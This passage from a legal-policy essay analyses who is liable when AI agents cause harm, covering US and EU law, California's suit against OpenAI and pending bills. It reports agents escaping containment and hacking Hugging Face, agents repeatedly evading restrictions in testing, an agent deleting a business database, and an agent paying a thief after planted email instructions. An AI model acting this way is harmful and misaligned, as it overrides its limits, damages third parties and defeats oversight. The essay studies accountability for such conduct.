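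Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, also reports that there are few precedents on how careful companies must be when they develop AI tools. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was unclear whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Later victims may find it easier to prove carelessness than the first ones. For instance, once Replit had isolated its live databases, a competitor that had not done so would find it harder to argue that the precaution was unreasonable.

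Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go forward. Other courts may decide differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, describes the results so far as inconsistent because the existing rules were meant for tangible goods.

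The hardest part of a product liability claim over an agent may be proving the defect. American courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonably available. The developer of the shop's model could reply that there was none, because no language model reliably ignores planted instructions. The claimant could answer that ordinary software around the model could have refused to pay an account number found only in an email. That is a good argument, but it shifts the claim from the model's developer to whoever built or configured the rest of the agent. UIC Law Library also notes that a system that changes after release has no fixed design to examine. Product liability, like negligence, usually doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it suits a robot that injures someone better than an agent that sends money to a thief.

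### Hacking laws and intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires intent. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that a person who knowingly used a previously unknown flaw to enter another company's systems would be committing a crime. An agent may do the same while pursuing a harmless goal that someone else set. The law professor Gabriel Weil fears that nobody would be liable in some cases of this kind (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

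Three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr think existing law may reach further. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points to a CFAA clause about anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". A company could be reckless in this sense if it tells a powerful model to exploit software flaws, switches off the model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. The CFAA also lets victims sue, so Hugging Face could try the same argument against OpenAI.

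However, recklessness in this clause applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues rely on two precedents in which a person or company did intend to reach other people's machines. Robert Morris released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. Porsche sent a remote update to a customer's car, which allegedly caused damage Porsche had not intended. To use these cases against OpenAI, a prosecutor would have to argue that anyone who launches agents trained to break into computers intends whatever break-ins follow. No court has ruled on how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

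An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, along with the risks, the containment measures and who approved it. Such a record can help rebut a charge of recklessness, but it can also hurt the company, since a memo that accurately describes the danger proves that the people who signed it knew about it.

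### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable who would not be liable under the ordinary rules. A claimant still has to prove carelessness, a defect or whatever else the claim requires. A company can no longer argue that the agent decided for itself, which is the argument the Air Canada tribunal found so remarkable. But it can still use a careful version of Matthias's argument and say that nobody could have expected a decision of that kind.

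### Explanations without logs in the EU

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates what companies do before any harm occurs. Regulators enforce it with fines, and victims have to look to other laws for compensation. It has its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Several of these rules would help to establish who did what:

- Under Article 12, a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
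- Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (roughly, the developer) and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially or turns it to a new high-risk use. Providers also need written agreements with their suppliers about the information and technical access they will receive.

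None of these duties applies yet to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. Mahale reports that on 8 July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the regulation's recitals, the reason was that standards were late and national authorities were set up late. Late standards are a fair reason for delay, because companies can hardly prove that they meet unfinished standards. Mahale cites a survey that found no agreed definitions for measuring how well an agent's records show where its results came from.

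The right to an explanation under Article 86 kept its original date and has applied since 2 August 2026. If a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. For the first 16 months, a rejected job applicant can demand an explanation from an employer that has no duty under the Act to keep the logs behind it. The employer could write a plausible account that neither side can check. Even full logs would leave some doubt, because Mahale found two sensible rules that usually picked different steps as decisive, and the records the Act requires would not show which rule a company had used.

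A deployer might argue that the right does not apply yet, because the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been deferred. The right would not help the refund customer anyway, because handling a shop's refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the old rules, from 1985, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product at all. The new directive includes it, except for free and open-source software that people supply outside a business. It also makes a defect easier to prove:

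1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The court presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
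5. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. Disclosure will help most against a company that has records and wants to keep them private, because a court cannot order anyone to hand over a log that never existed. The directive's recitals deal with missing logs by treating a product that lacks legally required logging as breaking a safety rule. But the AI Act's logging duty has moved to December 2027, so that presumption will rarely apply for about a year.

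The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. It excludes purely financial losses, property used only for work, and data used professionally. A family could claim if an agent deleted their photographs. Lemkin could not have claimed, even in the EU, because his lost database belonged to a business, and neither could the refund customer.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault claims over a misdirected payment, including the burden of proof.

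### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The two main claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, which avoid much of the difficulty with intent in the hacking law. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta argues the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out. The state also accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safeguards.

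A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a community. American states and cities have used the doctrine against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed success. It fits awkwardly here because the hack hit one company. California argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure and the wider public, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The case is therefore largely about risk, for which there is less precedent than for damage that has already spread through a community.

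The suit also concerns what Bovens would call accountability. OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, it answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. METR had agreed not to examine the company's response to the July attack. A court can compel staff to testify about that response, which could fill the largest gap in the public account.

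OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the company's constructive engagement with the attorney general. Similar trouble at other labs suggests that such behaviour is hard to prevent, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI should have resumed its tests in July after the warnings it had received.

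Bonta wants the court to stop the alleged practices, make OpenAI repay money that people and organisations lost and give up its profits from the practices, and impose penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only 200,000 dollars. The court could count differently, for example by the number of people misled, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to a company of its size. None of the allegations has gone to trial yet.

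### What Congress might change

None of the main federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected AI bills (2026) listed only one as enacted by 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

| Proposal | Main effect | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 (Durbin, Hawley) | Developers liable for careless design, missing warnings, broken promises and dangerous defects | Introduced 29 September 2025, sent to the Judiciary Committee |
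| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Duty of care for developers and deployers | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI AGENT Act, S. 5051 (Warner) | Duties for agents that act for consumers | Introduced in 2026 |
| Agent security bill (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Security standards for AI agents | Unveiled 3 September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Announced 1 October 2026 |
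| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers liable even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |

The White House prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm, but it did not specify what would happen if they didn't. Trump had already persuaded industry executives to sign safety commitments, which he called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

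Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave the best defence of existing law at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He argued that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, and that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could also be used against AI companies. The chatbot rulings support this, since courts reached them without any statute about AI. But the common law develops only when someone sues and a court decides the case, and many cases settle first. Bessent also assumed that creators are liable for what they build, which is still unsettled. Ohm did not think existing law was enough either, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

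The Hawley-Murphy bill addresses intent. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, while the press release carried by Targeted News Service only announces it. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the CFAA and set different liability tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, and it did not take reasonable precautions.

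If the bill had applied to AISI's test, both Anthropic and AISI could still have escaped liability. Anthropic knew that its model could hack, but it had built safeguards, which AISI switched off. AISI left the internet connection open, but it apparently expected the models' training to keep them within bounds, so it arguably did not know what would happen. The bill's standard for developers is also severe for a criminal law. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison, but "should have known" describes carelessness, which is seldom enough for a serious crime.

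Lori Trahan's draft would instead make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under a rule that does not require proof of fault, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, which OpenAI has largely admitted. It would not need to find out which of several decisions at OpenAI was careless. In another model bill, the Future of Life Institute likewise argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. This narrower bill would cover only catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, which it would treat much as the law already treats blasting with explosives.

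The drawback is that a developer would also pay for risks that others created. In AISI's case, a rule aimed only at developers would make Anthropic pay, although AISI chose the dangerous settings. The rule would be fairer if Anthropic could recover part of the money from AISI.

The AI LEAD Act would share responsibility in this way, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer would take its place and could try to recover the money later. In the earlier example of the false answer, the customer who lost 300 euros to a bankrupt developer would collect it from the deployer. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability under it, which would weaken the disclaimers that Nissenbaum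 complained about in 1996.

The same bill would be lenient toward the shop in the refund run. A deployer would count as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If it had done neither, and the developer was in court and solvent, the judge would have to dismiss the deployer. Putting 60 payments behind one button is careless, but it is probably neither a modification nor intentional misuse. The customer could still sue the shop under state law, which the bill would displace only where the two conflict.

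*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports on a bill by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that concerns security standards rather than compensation. Forkast describes House legislation prompted by the same break-in, presumably this bill, that would require tamper-proof logs, continuous inventories of agents and records tying each agent to its developer and vendor. Rules like these would not let a victim collect money, but the records might help the victim learn whom to sue.

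### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, take their model from medieval English animal law. Farrar explains that this law distinguished ordinary dogs, dangerous animals with owners, wild foxes and wolves, as a practical way to manage risk. The researchers sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether some person or organisation can answer for them:

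| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: New York's MyCity chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people copy and modify |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients or drives a car | Wolf: agents that earn money, write software and create more agents |

Owners pay for the harm that Pomeranians and pit bulls do, and pit bulls also need closer regulation. People mostly tolerate foxes, though the creator of a fox-like AI could be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. Medieval communities killed wolves. The AI equivalent would presumably be to prevent or shut down wolf-like systems, since there would be nobody to sue.

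The scheme is useful because it separates danger from ownership. OpenAI had trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, was running them on its own computers and could shut them down, so they were closer to pit bulls that had got through a fence than to wolves. Farrar presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario, which comes close to treating every dangerous system as if it had no owner, as people alarmed about autonomous agents often do.

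A rule from animal law would also suit this case. Traditionally, a dog's owner was strictly liable for a bite only after learning that the dog was dangerous, whereas the keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable from the start. OpenAI had seen its agents get around their restrictions in May and June, so under the rule for dogs it would have been warned before July. A system's place in the table can change without any change to its weights. If someone copies an open model, gives it money and walks away, a fox may become a wolf, and a court could not hold anyone liable until that person was found.

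### The case against new liability

At the Senate hearing, most Republicans on the subcommittee worried about China. Joni Ernst said that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind, and Rick Scott made much the same argument. Liability costs developers money and could slow some releases. But without it, Hugging Face or its insurer would bear the loss and so pay part of the cost of OpenAI's research. If the country wants fast progress for strategic reasons, it is hard to see why accident victims should pay for it.

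Others object that legislation is premature. In a December 2025 post on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, Bexis (2025) criticised the AI LEAD Act for relying on findings that probably referred to chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet established liability. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that this bill and another from Hawley would set back American AI and the economy. Waiting has some merit, since an early statute could fix in place a division between developer and deployer that soon makes no sense. The AI LEAD Act's treatment of careless deployers may be an example. But waiting also means that the first victims have to pay for the test cases.

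A draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball would set national rules for developers and leave in place the states' general laws on matters such as contracts, civil wrongs and crime. It describes a growing patchwork of state and local laws on how developers design and test models as a burden on small companies and open-source projects. This argument supports uniform rules more than weak ones, and a national law could be strict or weak.

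Some proposals would reduce developers' liability. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers when trained professionals use their tools, unless the developer acted recklessly or wilfully misbehaved. Her office argued that the current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk", according to NBC News. The proposal fits cases like *Mata v. Avianca*, where the lawyers had a duty to read what ChatGPT wrote and could have caught the error. It fits agents less well, because they can act before a professional has a chance to check what they are doing.

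Pearson (2026), in an American law journal, proposes protecting end users from negligence claims instead, because AI models are complex and unpredictable. This is reasonable for a consumer whose assistant does something bizarre, but less so for a business that gives an agent access to its bank account. Either protection alone leaves the victim someone else to sue, but a legislature that adopted both could leave a patient harmed by a doctor's AI agent with no negligence claim against the doctor or the developer.
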